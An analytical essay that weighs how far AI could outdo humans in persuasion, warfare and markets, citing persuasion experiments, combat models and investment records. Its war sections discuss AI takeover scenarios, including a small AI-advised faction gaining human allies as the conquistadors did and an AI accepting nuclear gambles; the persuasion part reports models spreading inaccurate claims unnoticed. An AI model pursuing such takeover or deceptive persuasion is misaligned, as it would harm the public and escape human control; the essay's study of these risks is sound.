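The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (range −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well.

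This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard speed as the main human weakness. But they also say that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and they chose persuasion as an example of a task where people are near the limit. In this experiment, the persuaders seem to have been limited by how fast they could produce arguments. The rules slowed them further, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A team with a file of ready answers, closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, might have done better.

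An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
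| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Information about the individual listener | 0.4 |

Each further point of persuasion gained from a larger model needs far more computing power than the last. If the trend continued, doubling a 12-point effect would take about 35 million times as much. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had already refined in their own ways. The researchers found no level at which persuasion stopped improving, though they mention theories of communication that imply a hard limit on how far anyone can be moved. They estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points. The 2026 experiments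 used newer models and got about 13. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues, but it gives no sign that persuasion is growing as fast as other AI abilities.

The other gains came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of making many claims quickly. Listeners rarely noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up.

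### Donations, petitions and real costs

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' figure has a range of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The researchers did not repeat the speed limit on the AI in this experiment, so we don't know whether a slower AI would still have raised more than the canvassers.

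AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions that required a name and an email address. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The paper did not compare AI with human persuaders.

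Their results also suggest that an AI's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Instructions to use facts were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Much of the apparent persuasion to act may therefore be a reminder to people who already agree, which is quite different from getting someone to act against their own interest.

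The prediction still stands as worded, but mainly because nobody has tested it. Giving a pound to charity is the kind of small, voluntary sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor discount, and signing a petition is a smaller one. The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Champion debaters lost to an AI by four to six points, and professional fundraisers lost by a factor of three on their own cause, which would not have happened if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in general. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why people are near the limit only when the listener has something to lose. One possible explanation is that such a listener may think harder and trust less. A better test would give people £20 and pay experienced salespeople to compete with the AI at talking them into a bet that loses money on average.

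### From a changed opinion to an election result

Evidence from real campaigns gives reason to doubt that large shifts in an experiment turn into votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine new ones of their own. In these experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign will contact. The paper's best estimate is that letters, phone calls and doorstep visits have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Its best estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, though on less evidence.

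There were exceptions. Contact many months before an election often changed how people said they would vote, but the effect faded before election day, and the same methods usually stopped working once the election was near. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and on ballot measures, which have no party label.

The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments moved opinions by about 7 points, but canvassing in these elections moved no votes on average. Although the experiments and elections involved different countries and topics, the contrast shows that a large shift in an experiment can fail to change votes. The AI's 13-point effect may also shrink in an election.

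The effect on a result depends on three quantities:

change in the result = share of voters reached × shift among them × part of the shift that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of voters, raises its support among them by 5 points, and half of that gain lasts until they vote. Its overall vote share rises by 0.10 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, or 25,000 votes in an election with 10 million voters. If all of those votes come from the main rival, the gap between the two changes by half a point.

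Assuming that half the effect lasts is a little generous for a conversation a month before the vote. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI had also increased donations to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later, listeners who had talked to it gave no detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus.

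Suppose one campaign uses AI and its rival uses human persuaders, and each reaches the same 10% of voters ten months before an election. With the figures above, the AI's campaign gains 0.10 × (1.9 − 0.4), or 0.15 points, if a one-point shift in opinion produces a one-point shift in the vote. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that the shift in the vote is much smaller in a general election.

### The cost of attention

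Getting people to listen is harder than the experiments suggest, because researchers paid their subjects to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate what persuading voters with chatbots would cost a campaign. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements. On one immigration question, both the chatbot and the teacher raised support by about 13 points at first, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

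The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version of the ad that offered $1 for a conversation, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, and each conversation had the five-week effect, a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people it tried to reach.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. They assume that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life and that an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot's estimated cost would also rise if real voters were less attentive to it than the paid subjects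 were.

### Loyalty, rivals and resistance

Kalla and Broockman's explanation for their result is that by election day, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care to remember. Most voters also agree with their party on the issues they have views about, so a new fact rarely gives them a reason to switch. Voters who hear both sides also respond less to either. These reasons apply to an AI too, however quickly it produces facts, but they depend on the vote having a party label and a lot of news coverage.

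Rival messages limit what a campaign gains even when each message works. If both sides in the worked example reach the same voters with equally good AI, the quarter-point gain disappears. Both sides would quite likely have good systems, because in the 2025 study a small open model with 8 billion parameters, combined with the model that picks the best reply, was at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The gains may not cancel out if only one side has such a system, or if the company that supplies both sides decides which positions its AI will argue for.

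Grace describes a possible low-headroom world in which people's resistance to advertisements soon improves along with the advertisements. So far there is little sign of this with AI. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. But these listeners had met the chatbot only once and had no reason to see it as an opponent. Diplomacy players, who knew that programs were competing against them, were quick to distrust Cicero's messages. Voters might become similarly suspicious after a few elections full of AI persuasion.

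### Where a small advantage could be enough

A quarter of a percentage point can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But campaigns can't tell in advance exactly which places will be that close, and they all spend most where they expect a close race, so voters there hear the most rival messages. Other small influences, such as the weather on election day, could also decide a result that close.

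Targeting has more room for improvement. Kalla and Broockman ran their nine experiments with Working America, a canvassing organisation that in some states held trials early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voter responded. In a short summary of the work, they report that in one state, targeting based on these trials gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). So the usual practice of experienced campaigners fell well short of what was possible there. The method worked only in some elections and needed a lot of money and expertise, but AI could make it cheaper to run and analyse many small trials.

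Persuading a few powerful people avoids several of these limits, since a legislator or a general has to listen to somebody and may be deciding an issue with no party label. Suppose a committee of nine is split five to four, and an AI has an independent 5% chance of changing each majority member's mind. It then has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of reversing the decision. If it reached a tenth of the voters in an election, the same 5% chance with each would move the result by half a point at most.

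Nobody has tested AI persuasion on officials. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points). But all the persuaders were strangers to the listener, while officials usually hear arguments from advisers they know and trust. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not extend to that case.

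Repeated conversations could also make the effect larger. If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total survives each month, monthly conversations would bring the shift towards 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. The real limit could be higher, because the shift faded more slowly after the first month than this rule implies. It could also be lower, because people who have heard the best arguments may be swayed little by hearing them again. The experiments on opinions mostly measured single conversations, so the effect of repetition remains uncertain. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a company that slanted its chatbot's answers would not have to pay to reach them.

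## War

The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises the political scientist Stephen Biddle's work on victory in battle. Biddle identifies three explanations that dominate military writing: the winner had more troops and money, had better weapons, or used its forces better. He thinks all three are plausible but none is empirically proven. The third explanation covers both how well an army fights and how well its generals decide, which need separate treatment because a good army can have a poor general.

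### What numbers are worth

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone. Suppose there are R red and G green soldiers, and each red soldier disables r greens an hour while each green disables g reds. Then

red losses per hour = g × G

green losses per hour = r × R

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, integrates, and finds that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, where R and G are the numbers on the red and green sides and r and g are their quality. If this value starts positive, red can never reach zero first, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because an extra soldier adds fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

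One hundred greens need more than nine times the quality per soldier to beat 300 reds. Three times the quality is not enough even against 200 reds, who win with 100 men left, since 3 × 100² is 30,000 and 200² is 40,000.

The result changes if the greens can fight the 200 reds as two separate groups of 100, one after the other. The greens then have about 82 men left after the first fight and 58 after the second. Splitting an enemy into N equal groups and fighting them in turn divides its strength by N. A general facing three times as many equally good soldiers would break even by fighting them in nine equal groups, one at a time.

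In Lanchester's equations, clever command can substitute for better weapons by dividing the enemy's army, but the gain depends on the enemy's mistakes. Even a perfect general cannot gain this advantage against an opponent who keeps his army together.

### Where the square law fails

The law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where American marines and soldiers fought an isolated Japanese garrison on a small island. Stymfal (2022), a US Navy officer, tested several versions of the equations on the battle for a master's thesis. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. A linear law, in which strength is quality times numbers, without squaring them, accounted for 90%, and a third version for 94%. So even this battle does not distinguish very sharply between the laws.

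Lanchester's equations fit larger land battles badly. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the German offensive of December 1944. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily data on both battles and found that the basic laws also described Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, poorly. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles records of past battles, lists nine tests on historical data in *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), none of which established the square law. The institute also claims that no test has ever shown the equations to apply to ground combat, which is hard to reconcile with Iwo Jima.

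MacKay expects the equations to fit poorly because they assume constant, tactically blind slaughter, and nobody keeps good daily records during that. Where good records exist, they probably describe a string of smaller fights. Iwo Jima suited the equations better because the defenders could not retreat and had no reinforcements.

Other researchers estimate the exponent from data. MacKay reports that the analyst Dean Hartley did this for a range of battles, and his fit implies that strength grows with numbers to the power 0.7. The table shows how much better each soldier on the smaller side must be, under each law, for that side to match the larger one.

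| Law | Outnumbered 3 to 1 | Outnumbered 10 to 1 | Outnumbered 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 9 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Linear | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 126 |

The last column extrapolates far beyond any battle in the data. MacKay also warns that the best-fitting exponents vary too much for the general model to be of much use in predicting a particular battle. Still, the choice of law matters a great deal to the argument about AI, because if the square law holds, a small force with superb machines loses to a large one in almost any open fight.

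MacKay gives a reason to doubt that Lanchester's square law holds for an outnumbered force with much better weapons. A few very effective units among many enemies find targets easily, while most of their enemies cannot bring their weapons to bear. He models this by letting the small side's losses depend only on its own numbers. If 100 greens, each 30 times as effective as a red, fight 1,000 reds, the greens lose under the square law, with a strength of 300,000 against 1,000,000. In MacKay's version, only about 223 reds remain when the greens are down to 50. If the square law applies from then on, the greens have 75,000 against about 50,000 and win. Such forces may therefore do better than the square law suggests, at least while targets are plentiful.

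### Differences between armies

Trevor Dupuy, an American officer turned historian, tried to measure skill directly. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, first estimated how strong each side should have been, given its numbers, weapons and position, and then how strong it turned out to be, given ground held, casualties and whether it achieved its mission. He called the ratio the combat effectiveness value:

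combat effectiveness = actual power ratio / expected power ratio

At Antietam in 1862, the Union general George McClellan had 89,000 men against Robert E. Lee's 39,000. Allowing for Lee's defensive position, Dupuy put the Confederates' expected power at 0.71 times the Union's. Judging by the battle's results, he put it at 1.16 times the Union's. Lee's army therefore did 1.63 times as well as expected (1.16/0.71).

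Dupuy found that German troops in the Second World War were on average about 1.2 times as effective as the Western Allies. In one eight-day attack at Kursk, the figure against Soviet troops was 2.4, meaning that 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 240 similarly equipped Soviet ones. He estimated that the British in the Falklands in 1982 were between 2.5 and 4 times as effective as the Argentine ground forces, though he had not analysed that war in detail. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) reports his claim that German soldiers inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered them, whether attacking or defending, winning or losing.

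Anything that Dupuy's model misses or misjudges, such as bad weather, a captured order, an error in the headcount or luck, goes into these ratios and looks like skill. Accidents should partly cancel in the Western average because it covers many engagements, but the value for Antietam comes from one day.

Taken at face value, the ratios show that some armies fought far below what others could do with similar equipment, but not how much better than the Germans an army could have been. The Germans still lost, both at Kursk and in the war, and Dupuy's explanation is that they were outnumbered. An advantage of 2.4 to 1 per soldier is enormous by the standards of war, but a coalition with enough men and factories overcame it.

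Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the decisive skill is a set of methods for surviving modern firepower, which he calls the modern system. Troops use cover, spread out, and move in small groups while other weapons suppress the enemy. Armies that cannot do this have suffered increasingly heavy losses as weapons improved. Between armies that both can, results have changed surprisingly little since 1900. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review, Biddle tested the idea on a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British attempt at one in 1944 and the Gulf War of 1991, and also on statistics and computer simulations. It did better each time than theories based on numbers or technology.

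If Biddle is right, the methods are already known, and the hard part is training thousands of junior leaders to use them under fire. An AI adviser could help a mediocre army with that, but it is much less clear what it could add to an army that already does it well.

Statistical studies of whole wars put more weight on resources. Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that relative military capabilities had the strongest effect on who won wars between states, followed by wealth and then democracy. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Michael Beckley argues that a country's level of development seems to be the main reason some forces fight better than others of similar size. Rich countries have both better weapons and better-trained troops, so it is hard to use such studies to distinguish Biddle's explanation from a technological one.

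### Individual commanders

Dupuy used the Antietam figure to score the two generals. He assumed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, credited the whole difference to the generals, and gave Lee 10 and McClellan 6. Readers of the article objected that a general can be competent or incompetent in countless ways, and that one person can hardly be credited with a battle fought across a large modern front. Shawn Woodford of the institute defended counting as a method but had "some quibbles" with the Antietam analysis.

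Another ranking shows how fragile such scores are. In 2017 the analyst Ethan Arsht compared generals' results in battles listed on Wikipedia with the results predicted from army sizes. Napoleon ranked far ahead of everyone else, while Lee did slightly worse than an average general would have done in his place.

Generals fight too few battles for luck to even out, and the best records are picked from those of thousands of commanders, so luck may explain some of them. Napoleon's record is long enough to be hard to explain by luck alone. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who had fought against him, concluded that in the Europe of his day even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy twice his strength. Dupuy's figure of 1.63 for Lee is below that limit. A superhuman commander could perhaps exceed it, but we can't tell by how much from the record of human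 generals. A machine could exceed the human limit if it comes from how much one mind can follow at once, but not if it comes from late orders and enemies who are hard to surprise.

### AI pilots and AI planners

Machines have beaten people most clearly in close air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights between programs, then matched the winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, against an experienced F-16 pilot. The program won 5–0. An equal opponent would do that about 3% of the time, so one match against one pilot is only fairly good evidence. The simulation gave the program the exact position of the other aircraft, which a real pilot has to see or infer. The program scored with head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. The fights also allowed only guns, whereas modern fighter pilots mostly try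 to kill with missiles from beyond visual range.

In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force moved to real aircraft, using software to fly a modified F-16 in close manoeuvres against an F-16 flown by a person. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is evidence that such software can fly safely near another aircraft, but DARPA did not publish a score, so the flights don't show whether it outperforms human pilots.

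One would expect a lot of room above human experts in aiming and reacting, as in the early StarCraft matches that AlphaStar won with bursts of very fast, precise orders. Planning is closer to what generals do. In one of a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025, officers and software from several companies worked out responses to the same battle problems. The Air Force reported that the software was up to 90% faster, and that judges found 97% of the best system's plans workable, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The people took about 19 minutes, so some of their failures were probably due to haste. A workable plan is also a much lower standard than a winning one, and nobody carried out the plans or tested them against an enemy who fought back.

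Crisis simulations have been used to test language models' judgment about escalation. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 200 national-security specialists in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and specialists broadly agreed but differed considerably in particular choices. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. Neither experiment yields a win rate against people, because Payne's models played only other models, and Lamparth's specialists and models answered the same questions without competing. Both simulations also lacked the pressures of a real nuclear decision, such as a frightened population, reluctant officers and the risk of the player's own death. Measuring AI's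 lead in strategy would require many games in which expert teams and AI teams command opposing sides.

### A lead in technology

The strongest case for a decisive edge in war rests on technology and hardly mentions generalship. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligent AI would do the work of billions of scientists and could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts this down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and aircraft.

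His claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive follows if invention runs at about ten times its old pace, since two or three years would then bring as much invention as 20 or 30 did before. At three times the old pace, two years would bring only as much as six did, and the analogy would lose most of its force. So the claim depends mainly on how fast AI can invent things, which is a question about science.

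The lesson of the Gulf War also depends on why the coalition won. Dupuy thought the Americans would have beaten Iraq easily without the air war, though with more casualties and in more than four days, because their soldiers were better trained. Biddle argues that the coalition's superior weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis did not know how to avoid exposing themselves to them. If either is right, the same lead in weapons would have produced a smaller victory against a skilled army. But this objection weakens as the lead grows. Good use of cover helped against the guns of 1944, but it might not help at all against billions of cheap drones that can search every ditch.

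In Lanchester's model, when two armies are equal in number, the ratio of their deaths roughly equals the ratio of their quality. The Gulf War figures would put that ratio between 70 and 170 to 1. By the square law, an army 8 to 13 times as large would have offset this advantage. Such a lead is decisive between states of similar size, but it would not be enough for a few thousand machines to defeat the armies of the world unless their owner could also build millions more. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply both the numbers and the quality.

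### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes three cases in which a small force overcame a vast one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca empire with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo argues that their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI might have a similar advantage over us.

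According to the same account, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault on the capital, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been about equal in size. The year before, without those allies, the Spanish took heavy losses fighting their way out of the city. So the conquest was more the work of a small group that took control of a rebellion than a victory of 500 men over an empire. Kokotajlo accepts this and thinks it makes the analogy better. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he points out that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI.

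The main objection is disease. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and much of his court, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived, and it struck the Aztec capital between the Spaniards' flight and their return. Critics add that many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs, but Africans were used to Old World diseases, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 19th century. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He argues that even if disease cut the empires' strength by nine-tenths, the invaders still took over regions about 1,000 times their own size, instead of 10,000 times. The critics reply that a state's power may fall by far more than 90%, because it also loses its chain of command, its harvests and its ability to act together. Nobody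 in that debate had evidence on how much power states keep after such losses, and the interpretation of the Mexican and Peruvian cases depends on it.

Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. But he wanted ports that his ships could supply and defend, and he left the inland empires in place. His success is better evidence that a small, skilled force can take valuable positions than that it can rule a continent.

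Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. Some expeditions did fail badly, such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Estimating the odds for a small, clever force would require counting every expedition by such a force, including the forgotten ones.

The main lesson of these cases for AI is that a small force can get the numbers it lacks from allies. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they hated Aztec rule, and they had no precedent for how he would treat them afterwards. Governments today know about the conquistadors, but they may still accept an AI's help against a rival if they think the rival will otherwise accept it first.

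### From a better weapon to a victory

An invention can't help win a war until it has been manufactured and supplied to troops who are trained to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, lists the usual objections to the idea that AI would let its owner dominate everyone else. A new weapon may need physical experiments and a great deal of energy, it may not fit into existing forces or work in the field, and its secrets may leak. Aschenbrenner accepts that frictions could slow things down, and he also thinks that China could easily steal American AI designs under the security in place in 2024.

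If both sides need three years to turn a design into an army, production time does not shorten the leader's two-year head start, but it does give the others warning and time to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper which pimpale summarises, argues that states which believe a rival is about to gain such power have a strong incentive to sabotage or bomb its data centres before it does. They could also form an alliance, as the Allies did against Germany. The leader could avoid this by keeping its lead secret, but a secret army cannot be very large.

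Winning battles may not be enough to win a war. Dupuy notes that the United States arguably won all its battles in Vietnam but lost the war. By the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's count, the weaker side has won about three in ten very unequal wars since 1800. In many of those wars, the stronger side could withdraw without endangering itself. A side that wanted permanent control and did not care about casualties would not have the same reason to stop.

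### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons limit what a state can win even with an overwhelming conventional advantage, because a losing state that has them can still destroy the winner's cities. pimpale describes three ways this deterrent could fail. The victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to retaliate. The attacker might destroy every missile and submarine before the victim can launch. Or the retaliation might not matter to the attacker, because it has shelters or missile defence or does not care about the damage.

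Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years in AI would be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that still launched. He cites the Iranian attack of April 2024 as an example of what superior defences can do. Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. If these had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

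Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, and defences have a 99% chance of stopping each of the remaining ten. If the ten interceptions are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Assuming only ten survivors is generous to the attacker, because one undetected submarine could carry dozens of warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation.

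The United States once had a lead of this kind. For several years after 1945 it alone had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people this would kill. In Grace's reading group, one commenter thought the early monopoly could have given America control of the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

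A third commenter observed that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of domination and destruction, while an AI without the same risk aversion might take it. An AI also has no cities to lose, but it would need power stations, chip factories and, for some time, the people who run them. A nuclear war would destroy all of these, so deterrence would still work on an AI to the extent that it depended on them.

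## Business and financial markets

Similar profits among well-run companies do not show that none of them could be run better. A company with a better method usually has to keep competing against rivals who can study what it does, whereas a general with a better tactic may win the war before the enemy can copy it. If one airline fills its seats by changing its fares every hour, the others soon do the same, and passengers may end up with most of the gain. The airlines would then earn about the same as one another, even though all of them had improved.

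### Why some profit has to remain

Share prices adjust even faster than products. If a trader learns that a $100 share is worth $110, her own buying raises the price until the opportunity is gone. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that nobody can profit from knowing more than others.

In 1980, the economists Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* why prices cannot fully reflect all available information. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything, nobody would recover that cost, so nobody would do the research. Prices would then reflect none of that information, and somebody could profit by researching again.

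In their model, a share pays out θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can observe ε. Traders who don't pay can still learn something from the price, though only imperfectly, because the price also moves when the supply of shares changes. As more traders pay, the information is worth less to each of them, since the price gives more of it away and there are fewer uninformed people to trade with. The market settles when both groups do equally well, which happens when

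variance of the payout, knowing only the price / variance of the payout, knowing θ = e^(2ac)

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of research. If a × c is 0.05, uninformed traders face about 11% more variance than informed ones. If research becomes ten times cheaper, they face only 1% more.

An AI that does the usual research more cheaply would therefore shrink the profits from research, once everyone has it. But the remaining gap measures only the cost of information that anyone can buy, not ε. An AI that could predict part of ε, which no trader can now observe, would have an advantage that the model leaves out, and would keep it until others could make the same predictions.

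### Luck and skill among fund managers

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) starts from the fact that all investors together own the whole market. If those who hold the market earn its return, active investors must also earn it on average, before costs. An active investor can therefore beat the market only at the expense of other active investors.

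From 1984 to 2006, American share funds as a group returned between 0.18 percentage points a year less and 0.13 points more than comparable passive portfolios before fees, depending on the benchmark. After fees, they trailed by about 0.8 to 1.1 points a year.

To test whether a few funds are still very good, Fama and French adjusted the funds' returns so that every fund's true advantage was zero, then redrew the return history at random 10,000 times. Before fees, the real funds had more very good and very bad records than luck alone produced in these simulations. The difference is consistent with true skill that varies across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. If so, only about 2.3% of funds are skilled enough to beat their benchmark by more than 2.5 points a year.

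Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that this test misses skilled funds. The redrawing sometimes leaves a young fund with only a handful of months, which can produce an extreme score by chance. The simulation then overstates how much luck can produce, making real skill harder to detect. Their corrected tests find more skill than Fama and French did, but less than an earlier study whose method, they say, often finds skill where there is none.

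Whichever estimate is right, skill is hard to see in a short record. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports that the finance professor Bradford Cornell found about 92% of the differences in annual performance among 1,034 similar funds to be noise. With that much noise, the repetition formula implies that a manager whose skill is one standard deviation above average needs about 46 years to have a 98% chance of beating the average.

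These studies compare managers with one another, so they have the same weakness as comparisons among Stratego champions. Fund managers study mostly the same companies and may all miss the same things.

### The Medallion fund

The record of the Medallion fund suggests that returns far above the market's were possible. The fund belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Gregory Zuckerman, in a 2019 book about Simons, put its average return since 1988 at 66% a year before fees. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports a calculation by the finance professor Bradford Cornell that $100 invested in Medallion from 1988 to 2018 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, against $1,910 in the American stock market. Medallion charges unusually high fees, 5% of assets and 44% of profits,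 but Duprey (2026), in *The Greatest Fund Ever?*, still puts its return after fees at about 40% a year.

Medallion did not have a losing year before fees in those 31 years. That alone could be luck, since a fund with an 80% chance of a gain each year would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, and there are thousands of funds. The size of the gains is much harder to explain. Cornell calculated that even an investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat Treasury bills would have turned $100 into only $331,288.

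That investor made 372 decisions in 31 years, while Medallion made millions of trades. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm, allegedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of them. If the bets were equal in size and independent, a trader with that success rate would be ahead 56% of the time after 100 trades, 93% after 10,000 and almost always after a million. Zuckerman adds that steady gains let the fund borrow large sums cheaply, which multiplies the return on its own money.

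A consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper thinks it is wrong to compare Medallion with ordinary funds, because Medallion is a technology business that needs little capital, which makes its percentage return look enormous. The objection is somewhat persuasive, but Cornell and others whom Whyte interviewed could not name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

Medallion also shows how size limits such an advantage. It has been closed to outside money since 1993. From 2010 to 2018 it earned more than 29% a year after fees, yet it stayed at about $10 billion, apparently by paying out its profits. Campbell Harvey, Liu's co-author, says that when funds with a good idea take on more money, the idea becomes less profitable. Two other Renaissance funds, which accept outside money and use different strategies, gained 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, while Medallion gained 76%.

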